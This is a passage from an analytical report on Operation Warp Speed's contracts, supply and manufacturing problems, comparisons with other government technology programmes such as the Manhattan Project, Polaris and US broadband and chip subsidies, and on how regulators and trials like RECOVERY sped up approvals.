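The flexible deals were hard for outsiders to follow. The Defense Department's entries in the federal spending database showed $7.2 billion going to Advanced Technology International, a firm that manages groups of contractors, but the firm passed nearly all of it to five drug companies. Agencies also failed to label at least $1.6 billion of these agreements as Covid spending. GAO points out that Congress and the public have no way to track such money except through the database.

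The contracts became public gradually, and KEI was still replacing heavily redacted copies on its page *United States of America* as fuller ones became available. Johnson & Johnson's $1 billion contract, which went through Advanced Technology International, lacked the usual protections against price-gouging, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Some Operation Warp Speed 3rd-party contracts lack consumer protections, HHS release shows*. Defence officials told GAO that competition between several vaccines made price-gouging unlikely.

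Hall and Packard defend the programme's record, saying that it gave Congress and GAO unredacted contracts on request and posted most of the large ones online, and that no company filed a protest with GAO. The lack of protests is weak evidence because, according to Issues in Science and Technology, firms have few remedies when they lose out on this type of agreement. Giving auditors contracts on request also doesn't help members of the public who don't know the contracts exist.

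The total cost is disputed, partly because estimates count different things over different periods. GAO counted about $13 billion in commitments by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The usual official figure is $18 billion, but D'Souza and colleagues report that Mango and Robert Kadlec, one of the programme's architects, put it at $26 billion to $30 billion. Hall and Packard's figure of $46 billion includes treatments, tests and syringes.

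### First in the queue for supplies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets federal agencies put a priority rating on a contract. The supplier must fill that order before unrated ones if it could not otherwise deliver on time. Officials listed the critical materials that all six vaccine candidates needed, and by December 2020 they had rated 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies.

Companies generally told GAO that the ratings kept materials coming. But a rating only changes who gets scarce materials first, and officials working on the programme reported that the ratings were beginning to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and of seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen said that companies might stockpile materials for fear of losing them to a rated order. The health department blamed the shortages mainly on worldwide demand, which is plausible because factories everywhere were trying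 to supply the same vaccines.

To increase supply, the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, some of them with makers of glass vials and the liquid used to grow cells.

### Fewer doses than promised

The programme had its first doses more than two weeks ahead of its January 2021 target, but the 63.7 million released by the end of that month were about a fifth of the 300 million it wanted. The shortfall is more serious if the programme had pledged to make all 300 million in 2020, as Fierce Pharma reports. GAO's wording of the goal gives no date for the full amount.

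Output then rose quickly. Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from late February to late March. The total reached 226 million on 29 March and, at 24 million a week, would have passed 300 million about three weeks later. The United States was short of vaccine for one winter, while many of its most vulnerable people were waiting for a first dose.

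Factories could not get materials or staff fast enough. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies such as chemicals and disposable reactor bags, which had usually been ready to ship within a week. Mango thought the lack of trained workers was a bigger obstacle than the lack of equipment. The programme's manufacturing chief had warned him that contamination nearly always starts with a technician who does not follow procedure. Officials asked the military to lend 16 people to do quality control at two plants until the owners could hire their own staff.

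Pfizer also fell short of a promise to supply 40 million doses. It blamed manufacturing delays, but programme officials said they had heard nothing about them. The officials had no one in Pfizer's factories who could have warned them. Pfizer has said that the promise was more flexible than Mango claims. The company soon recovered and exceeded its goal of making 3 billion doses in 2021.

### The Baltimore plant

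The government had plenty of warning about its worst manufacturing failure. In May 2020 it awarded $628 million to Emergent BioSolutions, whose Bayview plant in Baltimore was to make both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes the failure. The report may be partisan, since Democratic congressional staff wrote it about a Republican administration's contract, but its main findings rest on inspection records and company emails.

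Federal officials had found "failure of quality systems" at the plant on 1 April, seven weeks before the award. FDA inspectors that month found untrained staff and poor separation between work areas, which can let one product contaminate another. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote that "room to improve is a huge understatement". Production began in late July with some of the problems unresolved.

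Microbes ruined seven AstraZeneca batches that autumn. In March 2021 Emergent reported that it had cross-contaminated the two vaccines, and production stopped until July. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* puts the number of contaminated doses at 15 million, none of which reached the public.

The eventual waste was far larger:

| Doses | What happened to them |
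|---|---|
| 240 million | Destroyed for poor quality, late 2020 and early 2021 |
| 60 million | Expired in quarantine |
| 90 million | Destroyed for poor quality after production resumed |
| 135 million | Rejected later, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) |

That makes 525 million doses, compared with just over 180 million pre-shutdown doses that the FDA eventually released. When the government ended the contract in November 2021, it had paid Emergent $330 million.

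Emergent argues that everyone knew the risks and that programme officials told it to go ahead because of the emergency. It adds that the government originally planned for the plant to make 50 million doses of flu vaccine over four months, far less than the pandemic required. This argument has some merit. Officials chose a plant with known defects because they had few alternatives, and the company then tried to make two new products at once with an untrained workforce. For future emergencies, Mango recommends keeping a vaccine plant in operation with spare capacity and trained staff, since an idle plant is expensive and unready.

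In January 2021 the only authorized vaccines were Pfizer's, which the company made itself, and Moderna's, which came from other contractors, so the Baltimore failure did not cause that month's shortage. Backing several manufacturers had protected the programme from a failure at one of them.

### How much of this was the programme's doing?

The first doses, given on 14 December, were Pfizer's because the FDA had not yet authorized any other vaccine. The programme had guaranteed Pfizer a buyer and helped the company with supplies, but had not paid for the vaccine's development. A company of that size would probably have developed the vaccine during a pandemic even without the order.

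Events in Europe also suggest that Americans would probably have had a first vaccine at about the same time without Operation Warp Speed. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, is a German company, and the German government granted it up to €375 million in September 2020. Britain set up its own Vaccine Taskforce in April, a month before the American programme began, and backed the vaccine that AstraZeneca developed with the University of Oxford. Britain began giving people the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 8 December, six days before the United States did.

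Without government funding for development, the United States would probably have had much less vaccine in early 2021. In the four weeks to 27 March, the government distributed an average of 11.0 million Pfizer doses a week, 8.9 million from Moderna and 1.2 million from Janssen. Moderna and Janssen, whose vaccine development the government had paid for, therefore supplied nearly half of the doses. Some of that money, including $430 million for Moderna, predates Operation Warp Speed. The credit for it belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, unless one counts the earlier awards as part of the same effort, as GAO does.

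The programme and the early awards both depended on decades of earlier mRNA research. D'Souza and colleagues also point to a decade of publicly funded work on coronavirus biology, on delivering mRNA into cells and on stabilising proteins. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to work on its platform. Private money also supported mRNA research. According to Marginal Revolution, BioNTech hired Katalin Karikó, an mRNA pioneer, when she could not get university or government funding.

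The programme did less well with tests and treatments, which suggests that its methods were not enough by themselves. It eventually concentrated on vaccines and spun off the other two. Its treatment team assessed more than 50 potential drugs with 12 manufacturers, at a cost of over $10 billion. Hall and Packard credit the team with three authorized antibody treatments, which cut the risk of hospital admission by 70% in high-risk patients. This achievement was modest next to the vaccines, as the programme managed the supply of 3.9 million antibody courses, compared with 582 million vaccine doses delivered in the United States. D'Souza and colleagues found that the government was still slow to respond to needs for tests and treatments after the programme's first year.

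### Could another programme repeat it?

The economist Alex Tabarrok supported the programme from the start and worked on the research that called for even more vaccine candidates. But he argues in Marginal Revolution that large federal budgets will not solve other problems as quickly. In his account, the programme did things that people already knew how to do, such as running trials and making vials, on a much larger scale, and made no scientific discoveries.

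The programme was also lucky. Tabarrok considers Sanofi's vaccine a failure and Novavax's at best a modest success, and many vaccines that the programme did not back also failed. Germany had a similar experience with CureVac, one of the companies it funded, whose mRNA vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial. A government that had funded only CureVac would have ended up with a poor vaccine even though mRNA was the right technology.

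Tabarrok would want four things in place before trying again: known science, a willingness to lift regulations, benefits to society far above any company's profit, and people who are already highly motivated. The further the benefits to society exceed profit, the more waste is tolerable. He estimates that the social return on Covid vaccines was at least a hundred times the potential profit, so officials could hardly overspend. For most products the gap is much smaller, and careless spending could cost more than the time saved is worth.

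Those who want to reuse the model accept much of this. D'Souza and colleagues would reserve it for urgent national problems that markets neglect, that need unusual coordination and that have a clearly defined technical goal. They also think the science should be fairly mature. The Institute for Progress thinks the clear goal, purchase commitments, coordination and simpler regulation can work in other fields, but that a future programme may not need military logistics or factories built before approval.

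People disagree mostly about how many problems qualify. Tabarrok's example is protecting the electricity grid from solar storms, which needs no new science, though he admits few people feel strongly about it. The Institute for Progress also suggests a universal flu or coronavirus vaccine.

Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) includes carbon removal because companies have little financial reason to take carbon dioxide out of the air. A government could set a clear goal and measure the result. But a crash programme makes most sense when losses mount by the week. Damage from climate change builds up over decades, which strengthens the case for trying approaches one at a time.

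Alzheimer's disease is a harder case because companies already have strong commercial reasons to find a treatment, and nobody yet knows which approach will work. The Dartmouth article suggests borrowing only parts of the model, such as faster trials and pull funding, which is a promise to pay for a successful drug. That seems sensible, since the promise costs little if no drug succeeds, while building factories would be premature.

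Emergency cooperation is the hardest part to reproduce. Slaoui left in February 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues say ordinary bureaucracy quickly returned. Researchers were soon working on a vaccine against all variants of the virus. The Institute for Progress reports that one group could not start its animal trials on time because US Customs had delayed its monkeys, and nobody had the authority to tell Customs to hurry.

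## Why are other government technology programmes fast or slow?

Most large government technology programmes take far longer than Operation Warp Speed did. The best base rate comes from the US Defense Department, because GAO reviews its costliest weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the 43 major programmes that have fielded something took an average of 132 months, or eleven years, from programme start to a first usable capability. Another 17 that have yet to field anything are expected to take 149 months.

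The programmes below range from a few months to never. For the civilian ones, the clock starts when the president signed the law.

| Programme | Start | First use | Cost | Main reason for its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | Summer 1942 | August 1945 | $37 billion | Several technical routes at once, with wartime priority |
| Penicillin, United States | July 1941 | Mass supply by June 1944 | Tens of millions of dollars for factories | The drug already worked, and companies knew fermentation |
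| Polaris (submarine missile) | December 1956 | November 1960 | Several billion dollars | The Navy accepted a less capable first version |
| Ukraine's drones | July 2022 | Within months; over a million a year by 2024 | Over $1 billion a year | Ready-made parts and simple approval |
| Major US weapons | Varies | Eleven years later, on average | $2.4 trillion for 104 programmes | Immature technology and fixed requirements |
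| Replicator (US military drones) | August 2023 | Hundreds by mid-2025 | $1 billion at first | Quick purchases, then technical problems |
| US highway chargers | November 2021 | December 2023 | $5 billion | Inexperienced state agencies, then a federal freeze |
| US rural broadband | November 2021 | About May 2026 | $42.45 billion | Many approvals in sequence, then repeated bidding |
| US chip factories | August 2022 | First project complete in June 2025 | $39 billion | Waiting for awards, workers and customers |
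| Strategic Defense Initiative (missile defence in space) | 1984 | Never | $63 billion | The technology was not ready |

D'Souza and colleagues converted the costs of the Manhattan Project and the Strategic Defense Initiative to 2023 dollars. The other costs are budgets or spending at the time.

### Four programmes that moved quickly

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs about three years after the US Army took charge. A uranium bomb needs the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Physicists had several ideas for separating it but could not tell which would work on a large scale. The project therefore built production plants for three methods before it had finished testing them.

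The Manhattan Project used three methods to enrich uranium. One used magnets to sort a beam of charged uranium atoms, another pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, and the third relied on a temperature difference in a liquid. No single method produced enough bomb-grade uranium in time, so engineers ran the plants in sequence, each feeding partly enriched uranium to the next, and together they produced enough for a bomb. The portfolio calculations for Covid vaccines count each candidate as a success or a failure, so they leave out the benefit of combining partial successes.

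Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody developed it into a drug for more than a decade. In 1940 a team in Oxford showed that it cured infected mice. Two of the team took it to the United States in July 1941, where government scientists in Illinois greatly raised the yield by feeding the mould a by-product of corn processing. Companies then learned to grow the mould in deep tanks. In mid-1942 the United States had enough penicillin for about ten patients. By the Normandy landings two years later, it had more than two million doses.

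The Polaris programme gave the US Navy a nuclear missile that a submarine could launch underwater. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, the Navy brought the first deployment forward by accepting a shorter range. It also had the shipyard insert a missile section into an attack submarine that was already under construction. Polaris became famous for a planning technique called PERT, but the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky later concluded that PERT was less useful for managing the work than for persuading outsiders to leave the programme alone.

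Ukraine's government began its Army of Drones programme in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion. It removed import taxes on drones and parts, shortened the tests a model had to pass before the army could buy it, and allowed manufacturers a profit of up to 25%. Later it gave brigades money to buy drones directly. Most of the drones used commercial parts, and soldiers could tell manufacturers within days whether a design worked. Speed was essential because Russian jamming could make a model useless in months.

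### Why an ordinary weapon takes eleven years

GAO attributes much of the delay in American weapons programmes to starting them before the technology is ready. Engineers rate readiness from 1 to 9, and GAO generally treats a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has a pathway for programmes that should finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it had immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. One programme that began on this pathway, to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber, is now expected to take 14 years to reach a first capability.

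By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered the pathway with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. It was an easy case because it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

The Pentagon also tends to fix detailed requirements years in advance and then hold the programme to them, so a weapon can be obsolete when it arrives. The companies that GAO cites as models release a basic version that is already useful and improve it later, roughly as the Navy did with Polaris. Only 16 of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO questioned fully followed this approach or planned to.

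Replicator was an attempt to escape this system. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched it in 2023, and Asia Times puts its initial funding at $1 billion. The Pentagon promised "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. The exact number is secret, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the programme seems to have fielded only hundreds by then. Its former director said that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Responsible Statecraft cites reports of glitches and trouble integrating the systems. The Pentagon told The Washington Times that it has since moved the programme to a new group within Special Operations Command.

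Replicator missed its target, but fielding hundreds of drones in two years is quick for a department that normally needs eleven years to field a new system, even considering that small drones are much simpler than warships. Supporters say its real achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new systems, but this is difficult to check while the numbers remain secret.

### Chargers, broadband and chips

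In November 2021 Congress provided $5 billion for states to put fast chargers along major highways. The states submitted their first plans in August 2022, according to Atlas Public Policy's *NEVI Status Update Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal standards for the chargers followed in February 2023, and the first station opened in Ohio that December. E&E News reports that state transportation departments were cautious because they did not know how to build charging stations.

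By early 2025 states had awarded contracts for 990 charging locations. The new administration then suspended the programme for six months, and Congress later moved $504 million of its money to other transport projects. In June 2026 about 183 stations were open in 20 states, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Implementation of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Programs* (2026). Federal officials have also proposed that every component of a subsidised charger be American-made, which may cause another delay because no known charger would qualify.

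Private companies were meanwhile building chargers quickly. The United States added more than 18,000 fast-charging ports in 2025, and the federal programme supplied close to 500 of them, according to InsideEVs. Private companies also need permits and grid connections, so those cannot fully explain why the federal programme was slow. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because companies can choose the busiest sites, while the programme has to fill the gaps between them.

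The same law provided $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The Commerce Department set each state's share in June 2023. States then planned their networks, invited bids and sought federal approval for the results. In June 2025 the department dropped its preference for fibre-optic cable and told every state to cancel its provisional awards and invite new bids. By then Michigan had worked through 392 applications, Clark reports in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*. The department approved the last state plan, from Illinois, on 25 August 2026.

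A Nebraska company announced its first connected customer in May 2026, four and a half years after the law passed, though StateScoop reports that Louisiana seems to have connected a home slightly earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Nebraska's Vistabeam Turns on BEAD Connection* (2026) reports that the company upgraded three radios, which can serve 93 homes and businesses, within days of getting environmental clearance. The first customers therefore waited almost entirely for decisions rather than construction. Burying cable takes much longer than upgrading radios, and Michigan's contracts allow four years for it. States also still have decisions to make, because in November 2026 they received lists of further locations that may qualify, and they have about three months to settle challenges, according to Neenan's *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (2026).

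Chip factories are harder to build, but they too began with a long wait. Congress approved $39 billion in August 2022, and the Commerce Department announced its first final award 25 months later. The dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) show that 18 of the 19 companies with final awards by the end of January 2025 got them between 15 November and 17 January, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election and before he took office. Some had held preliminary agreements since the previous winter or spring. Officials could evidently finish negotiations quickly when they had a fixed deadline.

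The promise of money may have slowed some companies down. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the law to pass before submitting construction plans, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC cited uncertainty over its award when it postponed its second Arizona factory. But the promise also brought some work forward. A 2026 working paper that the Congressional Research Service cites found that chip companies were already hiring in June 2021 in anticipation of subsidies.

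The supply of skilled workers and demand from customers also affected how quickly chip factories opened. TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough people able to install the equipment. Intel moved the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. TSMC later brought its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted AI chips.

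By July 2026 the Commerce Department had made awards to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). By April it had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the direct funding awarded by then. Most of that was Intel's $7.9 billion award, which was paid in full. In August 2025 the government agreed to release the last $5.7 billion of Intel's award and drop the company's remaining construction milestones in return for a stake in it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Excluding Intel, the department had paid out about 22% of the direct funding awarded.

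GAO reports that officials certified the first finished project, a factory in Arizona, in June 2025, though construction there had started before the law passed. They also count all of Intel's projects as complete, including the Ohio factory it is still building, because the company has spent enough money on them.

### Testing the usual explanations

People who study fast programmes tend to credit the same few features. Each has at least one good example behind it, and each also has a case that breaks the rule:

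| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A single measurable goal | Polaris had to launch a missile from a submerged submarine | Replicator had a number and a date, and missed them |
| One accountable leader | General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project | Ukraine's ministries, brigades, volunteers and manufacturers all bought or built drones |
| Money that can move | Ukrainian brigades could buy drones directly | The Strategic Defense Initiative had plenty of money and fielded nothing |
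| A guaranteed buyer | TSMC sped up a factory when customers wanted its chips | Major weapons have a committed buyer and still take eleven years |
| Few parties able to block | Ukraine's wartime government could change rules by decree | Private charging companies need many permissions and still build quickly |
| Mature science | The F-15EX used proven technology | Broadband was mature but slow, and the atomic bomb was new but fast |
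| Shared urgency | Penicillin reached soldiers within three years | The F-15EX was fast without a national emergency |

A feature can help without being necessary or sufficient, so the explanations are still useful despite these exceptions. Some features also need a narrower definition. For example, a measurable goal probably helps more if it leaves engineers free to change the design. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, but it dropped one plutonium design in 1944 when tests showed that the bomb would go off too early. A modern weapons programme may have an equally clear goal but also hundreds of requirements that nobody can drop.

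"Money that can move" also means money that is available when the work needs it, which a large budget does not guarantee. Congress approved the whole broadband budget in 2021, but a state could not spend its share on construction until federal officials had approved its final plan. Chip companies generally received money only after finishing a milestone, so they had to finance the work themselves first.

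Arnold (2023) interviewed senior officials for *Innovation Governance During Crisis* and proposes a shorter list. She argues that government technology initiatives need the president's support and an existing policy model to follow. The charger programme fits her argument, since highway departments had no model for building chargers and the programme stalled when a hostile president took office. But a president's support is not enough on its own. Ronald Reagan personally launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the missile shield he proposed was never deployed.

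Separating technical uncertainty from the number of decisions that must be made in sequence helps explain why some programmes moved faster than others. The Manhattan Project and Polaris faced hard engineering problems, but a small group could decide what to do about them. Engineers already knew how to connect a house to broadband, but each house had to wait for a federal allocation, a state plan, a round of bidding, a federal approval and an environmental review. Major weapons programmes face both technical uncertainty and a long sequence of decisions, while Ukraine's first drones largely avoided both.

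This also explains why the usual advice helps only some programmes. A powerful leader can cut the number of decisions but cannot make an immature technology work. More research money can help with immature technology, but it would not have sped up rural broadband because it does not reduce the number of decisions.

Slow programmes also outlast the government that started them, and the next one can halt or change them. The charger freeze and the repeated broadband bidding both followed the change of president in 2025. So did the cancellation of $7.8 billion in chip research awards, out of $11 billion that Congress had provided. A programme completed in three years would have avoided these disruptions.

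### The crash programmes that failed

Lists of successful programmes are a poor guide to what causes success. Suppose a government has run 100 crash programmes, 90 of them under a single powerful leader. Twenty programmes succeed, including 18 with such a leader. Someone who studies only the successes will find that 90% had a powerful leader and may conclude that this caused their success. But the success rate is 20% both with a powerful leader (18 of 90) and without one (2 of 10), so leadership made no difference.

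The list of missions that D'Souza and colleagues compiled with a chatbot's help is skewed towards successes, because they asked for "important" projects and kept only those that cost over $1 billion. A search for important projects mostly finds the ones people remember, and people remember a success like the Moon landing better than a cancelled radar project.

D'Souza and colleagues' list includes one failure, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which began in 1984, a year after Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. They say it had the same features as Operation Warp Speed: a clear goal with a challenging timeline, money for parallel work, an integrated command and a committed sponsor. They also write that such missions can build entirely new systems rapidly, but this one spent $63 billion over nine years, more than the Manhattan Project, and never deployed a defence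 in space. Its supporters argue that it put pressure on the Soviet Union and advanced the technology behind later ground-based interceptors. Those may be real benefits, but they were not the mission's goal.

The penicillin programme offers an even better comparison, because it pursued two methods with the same wartime urgency and much of the same leadership. While companies were learning to grow the mould in tanks, hundreds of American and British chemists tried to make the drug from simple chemicals. Many experts expected synthesis to make fermentation obsolete. The chemists never found a practical method, and the first complete synthesis came in 1957, because the chemistry was much harder than anyone had thought.

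More recently, the US Army had yet to deliver a usable augmented-reality headset for soldiers after three efforts over eight years, according to GAO.

Even the eleven-year average for weapons leaves out failures, because it covers only programmes that fielded something. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. The Navy cut a class of frigates from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with the design. If such programmes deliver nothing, the average excludes them, so the expected outcome for a new weapons programme is worse than eleven years.

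### What slow procedure protects

Much of the delay in these programmes comes from rules that exist for good reasons. Clark reports that before the broadband programme, another federal agency ran a rural internet scheme in which roughly a third of the winning companies defaulted. The households they had promised to serve then had to wait for another provider. Spending a few extra months checking whether a company can do the work may therefore get people connected sooner.

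Competition can save a lot of money. Hawaii once expected to spend $95 million on its broadband network and will now reach the same locations for $31 million in federal funds. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge, estimates in *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) that the new rules saved $21 billion nationwide, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Some of the saving comes from replacing fibre with fixed wireless, which is generally slower. Illinois, for example, cut its fibre connections from more than 117,000 to 97,000 and more than doubled its fixed wireless ones.

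Environmental reviews protect people who have no part in the contract. The chipmaker Micron wants to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland for its New York factory, and local groups have asked for binding commitments on replacement wetlands and toxic chemicals. The Manhattan Project faced no such review, and it gave residents around Hanford, its plutonium site in Washington State, only weeks or months to leave. The US government now expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars cleaning up the site, several times what the whole wartime project cost, although much of the waste dates from the Cold War.

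Haste can also leave defects undiscovered. The Navy met its deadline for the Polaris missile and sent submarines on patrol, but in the 1960s engineers discovered that many of the warheads would probably have failed to explode. The missiles had therefore been less of a deterrent for years than anyone knew.

Milestones and audits give the government some power over companies that have taken its money. The chip awards usually include a date after which officials can demand repayment if a factory is unfinished. Intel no longer has construction milestones to meet, because the government gave them up in a deal for shares in the company. Taxpayers have gained so far, as the shares rose from $8.9 billion at the time of the deal to about $44.6 billion in July 2026, but that gain does not oblige Intel to finish a factory in Ohio.

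Slower programmes are not always safer. American weapons programmes have more reviews than almost any others, yet 46 of the 72 with cost data reported increases in the past year, totalling $122 billion. Officials can sometimes shorten a procedure without abolishing it. NTIA increased the number of categories of broadband work that qualify for a quick environmental review from 11 to 47. These could cover up to 95% of projects, and one state reported approvals in under 48 hours. The change is sensible for a new radio on an existing tower, where a long review would protect very little.

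## How quickly can regulators approve a product, and what does haste risk?

In a pandemic, regulators can approve a vaccine about three weeks after the company applies. An ordinary review takes most of a year, which is still a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Based on the average timelines that Pronker and colleagues found for vaccines, halving the review would save about seven months, while shortening the trials by a quarter would save two years.

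### What reviewers do with the time

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2020), asks a vaccine's maker for results from laboratory studies and human trials, evidence of quality control in manufacturing, and tests of the finished product. Reviewers check whether the trials support the company's claims and whether the factory can consistently make batches that match those given to trial volunteers. They then judge whether the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks for the people who would take it.

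Regulators spend part of the approval time waiting for evidence that does not exist yet, such as the last trial results or proof that a vaccine keeps for months in a freezer, and extra reviewers cannot speed that up. Much of the rest is spent exchanging documents. In the European Union, two teams from different national agencies each write a report, other countries comment, and the company answers three rounds of questions. According to *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines*, the authorities have up to 210 days, or 150 for an urgent medicine, not counting the time the company takes to prepare its answers. Using two teams guards against one team's mistakes. The safest part to cut is the time finished documents spend waiting to be reviewed, because that delay does not make anyone safer.

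### Emergency authorization, rolling review and reliance

American law sets a much lower standard for emergency authorization than for a full licence, but the FDA wanted Covid vaccines to exceed that minimum. In October 2020 it asked companies for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November but did not apply until 20 November, when it had enough safety data.

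Rolling review lets regulators start work earlier while still requiring the same amount of evidence. In an ordinary Swiss review, the company submits complete sets of data at fixed milestones, and the regulator replies each time with a consolidated list of questions. The standard timeline is 540 days, according to *mRNA vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Under rolling review, the company sends each part when it is ready, and reviewers ask questions as they arise. Reviewers can finish with the laboratory and manufacturing data while the efficacy trial is still running, so most of the review no longer delays approval.

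Rolling review is like at-risk manufacturing in that the work is wasted if the product fails. European reviewers spent months on CureVac's Covid vaccine before the company withdrew its application.

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine went through all three of the main Western systems in late 2020:

| | Formal request | Decision | Days | Type of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 17 November | 2 December | 15 | Temporary, for a single batch at first |
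| United States | 20 November | 11 December | 21 | Emergency use |
| European Union | 30 November | 21 December | 21 | Conditional, for one renewable year |

British reviewers began receiving data on 1 October, and the EU's review began on 5 October, according to *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US*. Counting from those dates, the British review took 62 days and the EU's took 77. *A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* gives 62 days for Britain and 21 for the United States, which makes the British regulator look three times slower, although it decided nine days before the American one.

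American and European regulators took the same time once they had a formal application, so their decisions came ten days apart only because the European application was filed later. For other Covid vaccines that both authorities approved, the median review took 21 days in the United States and 24 in the EU, according to *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*.

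Britain gained some of its lead by using a legal exception for emergencies. *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* points out that EU countries had a similar exception but preferred to wait for a joint decision. They approved the Pfizer vaccine 19 days after Britain and the AstraZeneca vaccine 30 days after. In return, they got a broader approval. Mezher (2020) reports that the British one initially covered a single batch, and the regulator had to clear each later batch separately.

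Reliance means accepting another regulator's assessment instead of repeating it. Since 2024, Britain has been able to decide in as little as 60 days on products already approved by certain foreign regulators, including the FDA. Reliance saves the most work for small countries with few reviewers. It doesn't help the first country to review a product, and it can spread one regulator's mistake to many others.

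Refusing to rely on others has drawbacks too. The FDA wanted an American trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine and never authorized it, while Britain began using it on 4 January 2021. Americans may have gone without useful doses that winter, but they avoided the rare blood clots that European doctors linked to the vaccine in the spring.

### RECOVERY: from protocol to answer in three months

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid, saved far more time than any of these changes to review. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers wrote the protocol. Richard Haynes, one of its leaders, told The Biomedical Scientist (*Which drugs work*) that this would normally take a year or 18 months.

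The country's chief medical officers declared the trial a national priority, so ethics committees, regulators and hospitals handled it immediately. Three developers built the main computer systems in 72 hours, according to Oxford Population Health. The trial also required very little work from hospital staff. It had one main outcome, death within 28 days, and took much of its data from routine health service records. The patient information sheet was two pages long, and once a patient consented, assigning a treatment took about five minutes. The first protocol was 22 pages long. A later 33-page version was less than a tenth as long as the protocol for an American trial of the antiviral remdesivir, according to BioPharma Dive.

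According to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, the design drew heavily on ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s that also kept the work of enrolling patients to a minimum.

The first decisive result came on 5 June, 78 days after the first patient enrolled. It showed that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were using, did not help. On 16 June the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was effective, after comparing 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who did not. RECOVERY's *Statement from the Chief Investigators* (2020) reports that dexamethasone cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. It did not help patients who needed neither.

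The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for emergency use on 28 March, with little robust evidence behind it, and withdrew the authorization on 15 June. The quick decision put the drug into use in the United States before a trial had established whether it worked.

RECOVERY could have been quicker still. It enrolled only about 15% of Covid patients in British hospitals, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3% to 80%. Faster recruitment would have saved lives, but probably far fewer than Knowlson, Torgerson and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. They estimate that recruiting half of all eligible patients would have produced the dexamethasone result by 9 April and saved 2,880 more lives by mid-July. The 9 April date is too early because the trial counted deaths within 28 days. Patients who joined on 1 April could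 not have completed follow-up until 29 April, when the first wave had passed its peak.

Most products cannot be tested this simply. RECOVERY tested drugs with known side effects on people who were already seriously ill, and many of them died within weeks, so differences between treatments appeared quickly. A new vaccine goes to healthy people, most of whom would not catch the disease during the trial even without it.

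### Infecting volunteers on purpose

A challenge trial avoids that wait by deliberately exposing volunteers to the disease. Researchers give some of them the vaccine and others a placebo, expose them all, and compare the results a few weeks later. They need perhaps a hundred volunteers instead of tens of thousands.

In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) proposed testing Covid vaccines by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus. The volunteers would all have been healthy young adults, who faced a low risk of dying and might well have caught the virus anyway, and they would have received excellent care in isolation. Supporters also point out that society lets people take the risk of donating a kidney to a stranger, and that getting a vaccine a month sooner could save thousands of lives.

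Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for Covid in early 2020 and did not know its long-term effects, so volunteers could not properly understand what they were agreeing to. A death might also have turned the public against vaccine research. Protection in healthy 25-year-olds is weak evidence of protection in 80-year-olds, who most needed the vaccine. Eyal and colleagues accepted that a separate trial with thousands of people would still have been necessary to look for side effects.

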